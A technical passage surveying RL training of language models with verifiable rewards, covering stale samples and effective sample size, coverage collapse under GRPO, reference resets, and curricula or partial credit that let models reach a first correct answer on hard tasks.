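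Another common remedy weights each token by its own ratio and caps that ratio, which avoids the long product but biases the update. GGPO avoids the problem by leaving importance weights out of its loss.

### Training on old completions

Zhang and Zhang tested this by varying the number of updates between sampler refreshes from 8 to 128, with the learning rate fixed. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks after 8,000 updates.

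| Updates between refreshes | GRPO | AGRO | GGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42.6% | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| 32 | 42.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% |
| 64 | 42.2% | 41.9% | 46.6% |
| 128 | 39.0% | 40.9% | 46.4% |

GGPO's accuracy hardly changed. At 128 updates, adding token weights capped at 2 raised GRPO's accuracy only to 40.7%. The results for 8 and 128 updates are averages of three runs, and the others are from single runs.

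A harder test used no refreshes. The base model generated one pool of completions, and each method made 400 updates from that pool without using any completion twice. The pool contained only groups with both hits and failures. Accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over three runs, changed as follows.

| Updates | GRPO | GRPO with capped token weights | AGRO | GGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
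| 80 | 37.6% | 54.6% | 54.6% | 54.8% |
| 160 | 38.4% | 57.9% | 53.7% | 59.3% |
| 240 | 38.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% | 59.8% |
| 320 | 39.8% | 54.5% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| 400 | 39.6% | 42.7% | 46.4% | 48.3% |

By update 160, GGPO's normalised effective sample size had fallen below 0.001, so in the blocks of 2,048 completions used for this measurement, the weights would have left about as much information as two completions. GGPO's accuracy still rose by more than four points between updates 80 and 160. It rose again by update 240, though by less than the variation between runs, and then fell by more than 11 points.

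### What a collapsed sample size shows

The low effective sample size shows that the learner has moved far from the model that generated the data, which may be why accuracy eventually fell. It also means that importance-weighted averages over these completions would be unreliable, but GGPO doesn't compute such averages, so the low value doesn't measure the noise in its updates. The lowest possible value was 1/2,048, or about 0.0005, and the measurement was already close to that by update 160, so it could show little further drift.

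A high effective sample size doesn't prove that training is healthy either. In the tests with different delays, GRPO's effective sample size stayed nearly constant even as its accuracy dropped at 128 updates. GGPO kept its accuracy although its effective sample size fell. GRPO clips the ratio between learner and sampler, which probably kept its learner close to the data. In the test without refreshes, the same clipping kept GRPO from learning much.

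When the weights do enter the update, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the effective sample size is more informative about noise, but it can still suggest the wrong cause for a failure. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, investigated four runs with capped importance weights in which the effective sample size shrank, the gradients grew and the reward fell to zero. The queue that supplied old data had reused its first batch of 48 completions for 33 updates, which caused the failure that had looked like a result of concentrated weights. Once every update got a different batch of equally old completions, the method learned steadily and reached 67% to 68% accuracy on grade-school problems.

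Pan also found that clipping never took effect in a version of GRPO meant to use it, because that version compared the learner with the learner's own recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's. When the sampler was refreshed every 96 updates, this version's accuracy fell from over 70% to below 30%, while capping token weights kept accuracy at 76% to 79%.

Token weights don't always prevent collapse, however. Bai and colleagues refreshed the sampler every 64 updates and trained larger models for longer. Two methods that used token weights collapsed on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Their own method also uses token weights, but it penalizes each token for later departures from a regularly reset reference. It remained stable at all four model sizes.

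In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests of GRPO on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They found that the highest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between sampler refreshes. In runs that collapsed, the time to collapse was also inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a run at a lower rate may still collapse if it goes on long enough.

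A long period of rising reward therefore doesn't show that a run is stable. Pan's unclipped GRPO ended at 74% to 78% after 100 updates with a refresh every 64 updates, but a 300-update run peaked at 82% and finished at 72%. By the same reasoning, Zhang and Zhang showed that GGPO is stable at a delay of 128 for only the one learning rate they tested, and the delay limit might be lower at a higher rate.

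These measurements also miss the prompts where coverage is worst. Zhang and Zhang compute the effective sample size after discarding uniform groups. A prompt whose pass rate had fallen to zero would produce only failures, so it would be discarded and would not affect the reported value.

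## How training can make correct answers rarer

Sampling from the current policy helps only if that policy still produces the answers it must learn from. An update can raise the average reward while making some good answers rarer, even when every completion comes from the current policy. How this happens depends on whether rewards are graded or only 0 and 1.

### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues, who defined the coverage coefficient, prove that training can make correct answers rarer with REINFORCE, the simple algorithm on which GRPO builds. REINFORCE moves the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. They assume exact gradients, as if each update averaged over infinitely many fresh completions, so sampling noise and stale data can't explain the result.

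The example has one prompt and three kinds of answer. The best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6. A fairly good answer has a reward just below 1 and a starting probability of 1/3. Many poor answers with a reward of 0 share the remaining half. The coverage coefficient, which here counts only the best answer, is 6. The model stores one score per answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

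An update changes an answer's score by

learning rate × the answer's probability × (its reward − the average reward).

The two good answers beat the average by almost the same amount, but the fairly good one is twice as likely, so its score rises twice as fast. This makes it even more likely and widens its lead. Each poor answer is so unlikely that its score hardly changes.

Let a and g be the exponentials of the scores of the best answer and the fairly good answer, scaled to start at 1/6 and 1/3. The exponentials for the poor answers, on the same scale, add up to a total that stays close to 1/2. If the difference in reward is negligible, a and g each grow in proportion to their own square, so 1/a − 1/g keeps its starting value of 3. This means a stays below 1/3 however large g becomes, so the best answer's probability approaches zero as g grows.

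| Best answer | Fairly good answer | Poor answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 14.3% | 57.1% | 28.6% | 0.71 |
| 5.4% | 86.0% | 8.6% | 0.91 |
| 0.65% | 98.4% | 0.98% | 0.99 |
| 0.07% | 99.8% | 0.10% | 0.999 |

If the best answer earns even slightly more reward than the others, training eventually makes it the most likely. But its score rises at a rate proportional to its probability, so it recovers most slowly when it is rarest.

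In the theorem, the two good answers differ in reward by 3ε, and there are about 1/ε poor answers. The best answer's probability must fall below 7e^(−1/(4√ε)) before training can settle within ε of the best reward, and the number of steps needed grows exponentially in 1/√ε. For ε = 0.0001, the probability falls below one in ten billion, whereas 17 samples from the base model would have a 95% chance of including the best answer.

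The bound is weak for larger ε. At ε = 0.01, it guarantees only that the probability ends up below 0.57, where it started. When ε is small enough for the bound to matter, the two good answers have almost the same reward, so a developer who cares only about average reward loses little.

Huang and colleagues also ran a version with a larger difference, using rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. They lowered the best answer's starting probability to 1/16 to make the effect easier to see. The average reward plateaued for a long time, and REINFORCE needed 7,364 steps to reach 0.99.

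### Why 0/1 rewards need another explanation

This mechanism requires graded rewards. With a 0/1 reward and a single prompt, the expected reward is the pass rate, so exact gradient ascent with small enough steps never lowers the pass rate. With a KL penalty, the pass rate still can't fall below the base model's. The penalised objective starts at the base model's pass rate and never falls, and the pass rate is never below the objective because the penalty is never negative.

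Many training runs use graded rewards. If a program's reward is the share of test cases it passes, a program that passes nine out of ten can serve as the fairly good answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's format reward also gave partial credit to wrong answers.

With 0/1 rewards, correct answers can become rarer only because real training departs from the ideal case. Real training estimates each update from a small group of completions, so one correct solution can crowd out another. It also uses one network for many prompts, so the pass rate can fall on one prompt while the average rises.

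### One correct solution can crowd out another

Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of p, and a rare type of correct solution accounts for τ of that probability. Plyusov and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of N completions produces an update but contains no example of the rare solution:

(1 − τ)^N − (p − τ)^N − (1 − p)^N.

The first term is the chance that all N completions miss the rare solution. The other two remove all-correct and all-fail groups, which produce no update. For p = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the results are:

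| Group size | Chance of an update without the rare solution |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 128 | 8% |

Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare solution. The risk is highest at the intermediate sizes that developers commonly use.

Plyusov and colleagues analyze such an update in a simplified model where every answer has its own score. Let S be the total probability of the distinct correct answers in the group. With a 0/1 reward, the update raises the score of each sampled correct answer in proportion to its probability times 1 − S. It lowers the score of every other answer, including correct ones the group missed, in proportion to its probability times S.

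In the example, suppose one common solution has the remaining 48% of the probability on correct answers, and the 50% on wrong answers is spread over many of them. The group contains the common solution and some failures, so S is about 0.48. With a step size of 0.1, the common solution rises from 48% to 48.6% and the rare one falls from 2% to 1.97%. Most of this fall comes from renormalisation, because raising the common solution's score lowers the probability of everything else. The pass rate still rises, from 50% to 50.6%.

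Crowding out doesn't lower pass@k on this prompt, since pass@k depends only on the total probability of correct answers. It can hurt performance on another prompt if that prompt requires the method used in the rare solution.

A simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, showed the same pattern. The total probability of correct answers rose at every group size. But at intermediate sizes, the correct answers that became less likely had started with most of that probability.

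### Testing group size and a remedy

Plyusov and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes. They also tested their own remedy, F-GRPO, which multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − X/N)^γ,

where X is the number of hits. They recommend starting with γ = 0.5. In a group of eight, this multiplies the advantages by 0.94 if there is one hit and by 0.35 if there are seven. Training thus puts less effort into prompts that the model already solves reliably. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

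| Method | Group size | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 8 | 37.2% | 72.0% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

For GRPO, pass@256 was lowest at a group size of eight, which is consistent with the formula. Plyusov and colleagues also measured the probability of a fixed set of correct completions that were rare under the base model. That probability fell least at a group size of two and most at eight.

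F-GRPO matched the pass@256 of GRPO with groups of 32 while using a quarter of the completions. Much of its 6.2-point gain may come from making smaller updates, since a lower learning rate, chosen to match F-GRPO's average reduction in the size of the advantages, recovered 5.1 points. F-GRPO's weighting still gave better single-answer accuracy than the lower learning rate. Across three models and three training algorithms, the weighting raised pass@256 on mathematics by an average of 3.9 points.

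F-GRPO gives every completion in a group the same multiplier, so it doesn't give a rare solution more weight than a common one in the same group. It also can't create a training signal when every completion in the group fails.

In a maze experiment, the verifier accepted only one sequence of moves per maze, so one correct answer could not crowd out another for the same prompt. Pass@k still fell early in training. By the end, GRPO's pass@256 ranged from 67.3% to 76.9% across group sizes, barely above its pass@1 of 65.6% to 75.8%. The model had become almost deterministic, so retrying a maze it had failed rarely helped. F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 reached a pass@256 of 75.9% to 96.5%. Its pass@1 was nearly as high, which suggests that it solved more mazes reliably without making answers much more varied.

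### Losing a prompt before its first hit

When each prompt has only one correct answer, a fall in pass@k must come from a lower pass rate on some prompts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes such losses to shared parameters. Zhou studies pass@k inversion, in which training raises pass@1 but the trained model does worse than its base model when both get many attempts.

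Zhou expects the losses to occur mainly on boundary prompts, which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. Their pass rates therefore lie between about 0.2% and 10%. When answers are sampled in groups of eight, most groups for a prompt with a 1% pass rate contain no correct answer, so they provide no training signal to preserve the rare correct ones. Meanwhile, updates from easier prompts change the same network and may lower the pass rate before a correct answer is first sampled.

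Suppose this prompt gets eight completions each time it comes up, and training on other prompts halves its pass rate between visits. The expected number of correct completions is 0.08 on the first visit, 0.04 on the second, and so on, for a total of 0.16. The chance of ever getting a correct completion is therefore only about 15%, however long training continues. Sampling from the unchanged base model would almost certainly produce one eventually, because its pass rate on this prompt would not fall.

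Zhou describes the end state of training with a threshold rule. If the base pass rate p is at or above some threshold, the trained model always succeeds, which raises pass@k by (1 − p)^k. Below the threshold, it always fails, which lowers pass@k by 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For example, suppose half the prompts start training with a pass rate of 0.5 and end at 1, while the other half start at 0.05 and end at 0. Average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 50%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The rule describes the result of such a commitment, but it doesn't prove that GRPO must reach it.

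Zhou's remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA), draws eight completions from the frozen base model for each prompt. If at least one is correct, the prompt gets ordinary GRPO training. Otherwise, training applies only a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the base model on that prompt. Training repeats this test every 100 steps because it is noisy. A prompt with a 10% pass rate has a 43% chance of producing no correct completions in eight draws.

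Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH problems with three random seeds. PBA gave better pass@1 and coverage at high k than GRPO with the same settings. In a separate test on 3,000 prompts, GRPO lost boundary prompts that the base model could solve, while PBA preserved rare correct completions. This result supports Zhou's prediction of where the losses occur, but it doesn't directly show that the pass rate fell before the first hit, because Zhou didn't estimate when each loss happened.

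PBA has two drawbacks. On a protected prompt, it doesn't use the reward, even if the current model finds a correct answer. It also estimates the penalty from the current model's completions, so it can't bring back a solution that the model has stopped sampling, and the protection has to start before that happens.

### Why a fixed penalty can be too weak or too strong

The three-answer example shows why a single fixed penalty for moving away from the base model may not prevent these losses. The model comes within ε of the best reward only if the best answer goes from half as likely as the fairly good one to at least twice as likely. The Boltzmann target multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^(3ε/β), so this fourfold increase requires β to be at most 3ε/ln 4, or about 2.2ε.

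For ε = 0.0001, β can't exceed about 0.0002. The penalty in effect gives an answer a bonus of β times the logarithm of how much rarer it has become than under the base model. At this β, an answer a million times rarer gets a bonus of only 0.003, so the penalty becomes noticeable only after the best answer has almost disappeared.

A strong penalty preserves coverage but limits improvement. At β = 1, the Boltzmann target assigns a probability of 24% to the best answer, 49% to the fairly good answer and 27% to the poor answers. The best answer becomes more likely, but the average reward reaches only about 0.73.

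Resetting the reference policy to this new policy allows another step of the same size. After three exact rounds, the probabilities are about 32%, 64% and 5%. The boost from an exact round depends only on an answer's reward, so the best answer gains slightly on the fairly good one each time. Ordinary gradient steps instead favour whichever of the two is already more common.

### What repeated resets guarantee

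Huang and colleagues prove that this can also work when each round is only approximate. Their framework, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), resets the reference at the start of every round and then trains towards the new Boltzmann target. Let C be the base model's coverage coefficient and T the number of rounds. The theorem requires the KL divergence between each new policy and its target to be at most

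1 / (64 × C × T² × ln(eT)).

The final policy's average reward is then within β × ln(2C)/T of the best possible. On most prompts, every policy during training gives the best answers at least half their base probability.

For C = 6, β = 1 and a shortfall of at most 0.01, the formula requires 249 rounds, and the divergence in each round must stay below about 6 × 10⁻⁹. "Most prompts" means at least 80% of them. If any prompt has a pass rate of zero, C is infinite and the result provides no guarantee.

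The theorem applies to any type of model, but an algorithm still has to meet the theorem's tolerance. Huang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of several algorithms can meet it when the model is a softmax linear policy, which computes each score as a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights. The reward must also be a weighted sum of the same features. For a given problem of this kind, the number of samples and gradient steps their main algorithm needs grows roughly as C/ε³, instead of exponentially in 1/√ε.

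These results treat a completion as a single choice and cover only tasks with one answer, without repeated interaction. In a large network, all the features change during training. The proofs also don't show that an optimiser can reach the required accuracy.

The tolerance may be stricter than necessary. In the experiment with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, resetting the reference every 100 steps cut the time to reach an average reward of 0.99 from 7,364 steps to 2,911. Resetting it every 10 steps cut the time to 520 steps, even though this left less time to fit each target. Both runs with resets used a penalty about 30 times as strong as the run with a fixed reference.

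The guarantee also covers a version that draws a new batch for every gradient step. That version still needs a strong penalty for moving away from a regularly reset reference, so frequently refreshing the sampler doesn't remove the need to reset the reference.

### Why resets helped GGPO but not GRPO

Zhang and Zhang compared reset schedules for GRPO, AGRO and GGPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model from their other tests. In every run, the latest model generated new completions every eight updates, so the runs differed only in how they handled the reference. The table gives average accuracy on the same five benchmarks after 8,000 updates.

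| Method | Fixed reference | Reset every 160 updates | Reset every 320 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.64% | 42.40% | 42.48% |
| AGRO | 41.48% | 45.07% | 43.86% |
| GGPO | 32.96% | 46.58% | 44.96% |

The results for each method's default setting (the fixed reference for GRPO and resets every 160 updates for the others) come from three runs, and the remaining results come from single runs. GGPO's gain of 13.6 points is far larger than the standard deviation of 0.16 points across its three default runs. The small differences for GRPO suggest that resets did not help it.

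GRPO calculates its advantages from the rewards alone and adds a small KL penalty against the reference, so changing the reference changes only that penalty. GGPO and AGRO compare adjusted rewards that include the log ratio of learner to reference, so the reference is part of their main training signal.

In GGPO, this adjustment also determines how much weight the update gives each correct completion. A completion that has become much more likely since the last reset gets less weight than one whose probability has changed little. With a fixed reference, these differences build up over the whole run and can concentrate the weight on a few completions. Near the end of training, the average log ratio was 6.0 with a fixed reference and 0.6 with resets every 160 updates.

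A further test suggests that much of GGPO's problem came from the outdated reference. Zhang and Zhang calculated the weights from the rewards alone, without the reference. This version reached 45.12% in a single run, 12 points above GGPO with a fixed reference and only 1.5 points below GGPO with resets.

The comparison is weak evidence that resets prevent coverage collapse, because it measured single-answer accuracy and didn't track rare answers. The rewards were also 0 or 1, so the mechanism in the three-answer example doesn't apply directly. The comparison does show that fresh samples can't make up for a poorly chosen reference when the reference shapes the update.

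Resets can also make an earlier loss harder to undo. As long as the base model is the reference, the Boltzmann target keeps rare solutions in their original proportions to other correct answers. If training has made one of them a thousand times rarer, a reset carries that loss into the next target. Resets therefore conflict with Zhou's remedy, which keeps the base model as the reference on prompts where it produced no hit. The guarantee for resets avoids this conflict only by requiring each round to stay close enough to its target to prevent large losses on most prompts.

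## Learning a hard task from easier tasks and partial credit

Because prompts share parameters, training on other prompts can raise or lower the pass rate on a prompt before the model has sampled a correct answer to it. The Boltzmann target keeps a pass rate of zero at zero, but it is defined separately for each prompt, so it doesn't limit what a network can learn from other prompts.

The earlier example task needs 20 correct steps in a row, so its pass rate is about one in a million if the model gets each step right with probability 0.5. An easier task that needs only four steps of the same kind has a pass rate of about 6%. About 40% of groups of eight completions to the easier task contain at least one correct answer, so training can start there. If this training raises the chance of a correct step to 0.95, the pass rate on the hard task rises to 36%, even though the model has never sampled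 a correct answer to it.

Transfer can even make it possible to sample a correct token that previously had zero chance of being sampled. In the earlier example, top-p decoding at 0.95 excluded a correct token with a probability of 4%. If training on other prompts raises this probability to 10%, top-p no longer excludes the token.

Such transfer depends on whether the network solves the other prompts with steps that the hard prompt also needs.

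### A task on which every method scored zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on star graphs, in which several branches lead from a centre. The model gets a list of connections between numbered nodes and must write the path from the centre to the end of one particular branch. In the hard version, there are ten branches and each path has ten nodes. A model that chose a branch at random and followed it without error would be right one time in ten. The model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never produced a correct path.

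Training first used only hard graphs, with five completions per prompt. Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, never received any reward. This was expected, since failures on an isolated task can't make a first success more likely. Three methods meant to cope better with rare rewards also received none.

Two of them, VinePPO and Progress Rewards, give each reasoning step its own credit. VinePPO has the model finish its answer several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, then credits the step with the change in success rate. Progress Rewards uses a second policy, the prover, to finish the answers. On the hard graphs, all of these continuations failed, so the success rate was zero before and after every step and no step earned any credit. Prakash and Buvanesh ran both methods about five times as long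 as the others, but the result did not change.

Prakash and Buvanesh then ran Progress Rewards with provers built from models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Between 50% and 60% of steps now received non-zero credit, but the model being trained still solved nothing, and many of its answers degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too different from the model, since a step that helps a capable prover is of little use to a model that can't continue from it.

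The third method, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, rewards the model for getting at least one of N answers right, which should encourage variety. It weights each completion by how often the model fails. With N = 8, the weight of a failure approaches seven as the failure rate approaches 100%, so training strongly penalizes wrong answers when there are no right ones to reinforce. This made the outputs degenerate too. A stronger KL penalty kept training stable, but the success rate remained at zero.

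All four methods worked on graphs with three branches and three-node paths, where the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the hard graphs.

### Which easier examples helped

Prakash and Buvanesh next mixed easier graphs into the training data in equal proportions and left Dr. GRPO unchanged.

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Did the model learn the hard task? | Behaviour in training |
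|---|---|---|
| Five branches, five-node paths | Yes | Success on the hard graphs rose from zero |
| Two branches, five-node paths | No | The model often tried only two branches before answering |
| Five branches, two-node paths | No | The model looked up one connection and never backtracked |
| All three kinds | Yes | The average reward reached 1.0 |

In the two mixtures that failed, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. To solve a hard graph, the model has to follow a branch to its end, return to the centre and try the next one. Graphs with five branches and five-node paths require this too. Graphs with only two branches don't require a long search, and graphs with two-node paths don't require the model to follow a branch at all.

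The clearest evidence of transfer is that one of the models used as provers solved about 65% of the hard graphs after training only on graphs with five branches and five-node paths.

Mixing the data also made a schedule unnecessary. At first, every completion on a hard graph fails, so the model in effect trains only on the easier graphs. The hard graphs begin to contribute once transfer has raised the model's pass rate on them. A developer who doesn't know which examples will transfer can therefore include several levels of difficulty, although the completions sampled on hard graphs are wasted while they all fail.

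Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one artificial task, and they leave open how far the result extends to mathematics or programming. Their method also requires an easier version of the task that the model can sometimes solve.

### Partial credit as a warm-up

Partial credit is another way to reach a first correct answer. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested it on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the machines and wrote new puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen the solutions in pre-training. In the HAS puzzles, a program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject the rest.

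Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each. For a set of 100 problems, this means the average pass rate is below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence. Sun and colleagues then trained the model with three different rewards.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| The share of tests passed | Progress for about 100 steps, but fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test |
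| The share of tests passed, then 1 for passing every test and otherwise 0 | Under 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 steps after the switch, then a jump to nearly 100% |

Sun and colleagues don't isolate why partial credit alone stalled, but the reward may explain it, because a wrong program can pass many tests. If half of the test tapes lack the pattern, a program that rejects every tape scores 0.5, and one that checks for only part of the pattern may score much higher. Such programs are common, while the exact program is rare and scores only slightly higher. The best answer in the three-answer example of coverage collapse was also rare and scored only slightly higher than the common ones. GRPO's advantages are again zero if all the programs in a group pass the same share of tests.

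The all-or-nothing reward removes this attraction because a program that passes nine of ten tests now scores the same as one that passes none. This reward works only after the warm-up has made complete solutions common enough to appear in the samples.

### The long plateau and the jump

The model still received some reward during the plateau. Each training step used 16 completions for each of 48 prompts, or 768 in total. At a pass rate of 0.01%, a completion would pass about once every 13 steps. At 0.1%, at least one would pass in about half of the steps.

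Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking and attribute it to the discovery of a key strategy. Grokking originally meant that a model fits its training data and only much later, and suddenly, begins to succeed on new data, whereas here the training reward itself jumps. The jump doesn't prove that the model found the strategy all at once, because steady growth could produce much the same curve. If each step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, going from 0.01% to 1% takes about as long as going from 1% to 50%, but the first rise looks flat on a graph. GRPO should be even slower at the start, when most groups contain no successful attempt.

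The same pattern appeared on another puzzle family, REGEX, and with a 14-billion-parameter model on HAS. On REGEX, performance collapsed when training continued. Adding earlier successful completions to a prompt's group made the jump on HAS happen earlier but slowed the final improvement. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable.

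The warm-up didn't work on PREPEND, a harder family. The share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

As with the star graphs, an easier task helped when it required the same procedure as the hard one, and an easier puzzle family that did so could replace the warm-up. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on either REGEX or COMPR, which are about equally difficult, and finally on HAS. After REGEX, which like HAS requires matching patterns in the tape, the model learned to solve almost all of HAS. After COMPR, which treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers, its pass rate on HAS stayed low.

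Sun and colleagues also tested transfer on programs that predict the position of an object bouncing inside a moving or rotating container. They trained the model on six kinds of scene separately, then tested it on combinations it had not trained on. On several of these, its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%. It stayed near zero on scenes that call for a different kind of solution, in which special starting conditions make the object's path repeat perfectly.

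### When a correct step earns a signal

These experiments leave open which tasks a model can learn from final answers alone. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a simplified model that writes a solution in S steps. At each step it chooses one of several fixed skills, and the verifier checks only the final answer. For each skill at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

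ρ = (chance of success when the model uses the skill at this step) / (chance of success when it uses a different one).

The average update changes the skill's score in proportion to

P(skill | success) × (1 − P(skill)) × (1 − 1/ρ),

where P(skill) is the probability that the model uses the skill at that step and P(skill | success) is its share among successful completions. The first two factors are never negative, so training makes the skill more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1.

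Suppose that, whenever the right skills are at least as likely as they were at the start, the right skill at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training then finds the correct sequence with high probability. The number of updates is proportional to S²(1 + 1/α), apart from a logarithmic factor.

The proof counts only updates, and every update uses only successful completions. Even when the ratio is large, the model may therefore have to produce a huge number of failures before it gets the successes it needs for an update. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, and each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by λ. The ratio for a correct step is then 1/λ.

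| λ | Advantage ratio of a correct step | Initial pass rate | Average completions per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 36% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.32% | 315 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.00064% | 156,000 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.0001% | 1 million |

When any mistake makes the final answer wrong (λ = 0), a correct answer shows that every step was right, but correct answers almost never occur. When mistakes hardly matter, correct answers are common, but each one gives little information about which steps were right. Learning from final answers is practical between these extremes, where a correct step improves the chance of success even if some other steps are wrong.

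### Parity: many hits and almost nothing to learn

Parity is a task on which partly correct reasoning gives no advantage. The input is a string of d values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the answer is the product of the values at secret positions. The model goes through the string and either includes each value in its product or skips it.

Suppose there are three positions, and the first and third are secret. If the model includes all three values, its answer is right whenever the second value is +1, which is half the time. Every other wrong selection also gives the right answer half the time, no matter how many of its individual choices are correct.

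Now suppose the model makes each choice at random. If its choice at the first position is right, the other two are also right with probability 1/4, so the chance of success is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2, or 62.5%. If the first choice is wrong, the chance of success is 50%. The advantage ratio is 62.5/50, or 1.25.

For d positions, the ratio is 1 + 1/2^(d−1). With 20 positions, a correct choice raises the chance of success from 50% to about 50.0001%, and detecting this difference would take hundreds of billions of completions. Only one selection in a million is right, and successes from the other selections are lucky guesses. But because the pass rate is about 50% and nearly every group contains both successes and failures, a count of successes would suggest ideal training conditions.

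Barzilai and colleagues expect most reasoning problems to be easier than this, because a mistake usually lowers the chance of a correct answer.

### How a weak base model can learn the wrong solution

Even when correct steps can help, a weak base model may not benefit from them. In another example from Barzilai and colleagues, two prompts, 1 and 2, are equally common, and the model writes two digits, each 1 or 2. The verifier accepts 1, 1 for both prompts and 2, 2 only for prompt 1, so the correct method is to write 1 twice.

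Suppose the model writes each digit as 1 with probability q, whatever the prompt. If the first digit is 1, the second must also be 1, so the chance of success is q. If the first digit is 2, the second must be 2 and the prompt must be 1, so the chance is (1 − q)/2. Writing 1 first is more likely to succeed only if q is above 1/3.

The average pass rate is q² + (1 − q)²/2, which is lowest at q = 1/3. Training increases this average, so it raises q when q starts above 1/3 and lowers q when q starts below 1/3.

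| Initial chance of writing 1 | Initial pass rate | Final pass rate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 50% | 2, 2 |
| 0.4 | 34% | 100% | 1, 1 |

The model with the slightly higher initial pass rate learns the wrong method. Its average pass rate rises throughout training, but its pass rate on prompt 2 falls from 4% to zero. Successes on prompt 1 outnumber those on prompt 2, so training moves the shared parameters toward the wrong method.

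This outcome depends on how the prompts are weighted. The proof pools the successes from both prompts, so the prompt the model solves more often has more influence. If training instead collected one success for each prompt and weighted them equally, every success on prompt 2 would be 1, 1, and the chance of writing 1 would rise from any starting point. Guaranteeing a success on the harder prompt therefore changes which method the model learns in this example.

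### Breaking a long problem into blocks

An easier task can also be a piece of the hard one. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) study long computations that apply the same rule at every step, such as keeping a running total on a clock face. Suppose the base model gets a block of ten steps right half the time. A 1,000-step computation has 100 such blocks, so the chance of getting them all right is 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

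Their algorithm trains on the blocks instead and joins the resulting models to solve the full problem. Small errors would add up over many blocks, so it trains several models, each concentrating on cases the earlier ones got wrong, and combines them by vote. The number of extra checks needed because the base model is weak depends on the pass rate for one block and grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. Without the blocks, this number would grow exponentially with the length of the computation. Rajaraman and colleagues call this coverage expansion.

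The result requires a verifier that can check the state at the end of a block, but most RLVR verifiers check only the final answer. It also assumes that the rule is deterministic and that each step depends only on the current state and the next input. Many mathematics problems don't divide into steps like this.

### Letting the model write its own easier problems

When no suitable easier problems exist, a model may be able to write them. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues tested this with a method called SOAR in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026). They used two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a teacher and a student, and collected competition problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row. They used half of the problems for training and half for testing.

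The teacher writes 64 questions with answers, without seeing the hard problems. The student trains on these questions for ten steps and then attempts a sample of the hard training problems. The teacher's reward is the student's improvement on that sample. After each trial, SOAR normally returns the student to its earlier state. If the teacher's recent rewards have been high enough, SOAR instead makes the improved student the new starting point and keeps the questions that produced it.

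Sundaram and colleagues then trained new students on these questions together with the hard problems. On test problems from the MATH collection, training on the hard problems alone gave a pass@32 of 9.6%. Adding the generated questions raised it by 9.3 percentage points, while training on the hard problems alone with four times as many completions per prompt raised it by only 2.8 points. On HARP, another collection of competition problems, adding the generated questions raised pass@32 by 4.2 points.

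The true pass rates on these problems weren't zero, since the untrained model solved some of them when it tried again. Labiad and colleagues found the same with problems that had produced 128 failures. The experiment therefore shows that generated questions can raise very low pass rates, but it doesn't test whether they can lead to a first correct answer on problems that sampling alone would never solve.

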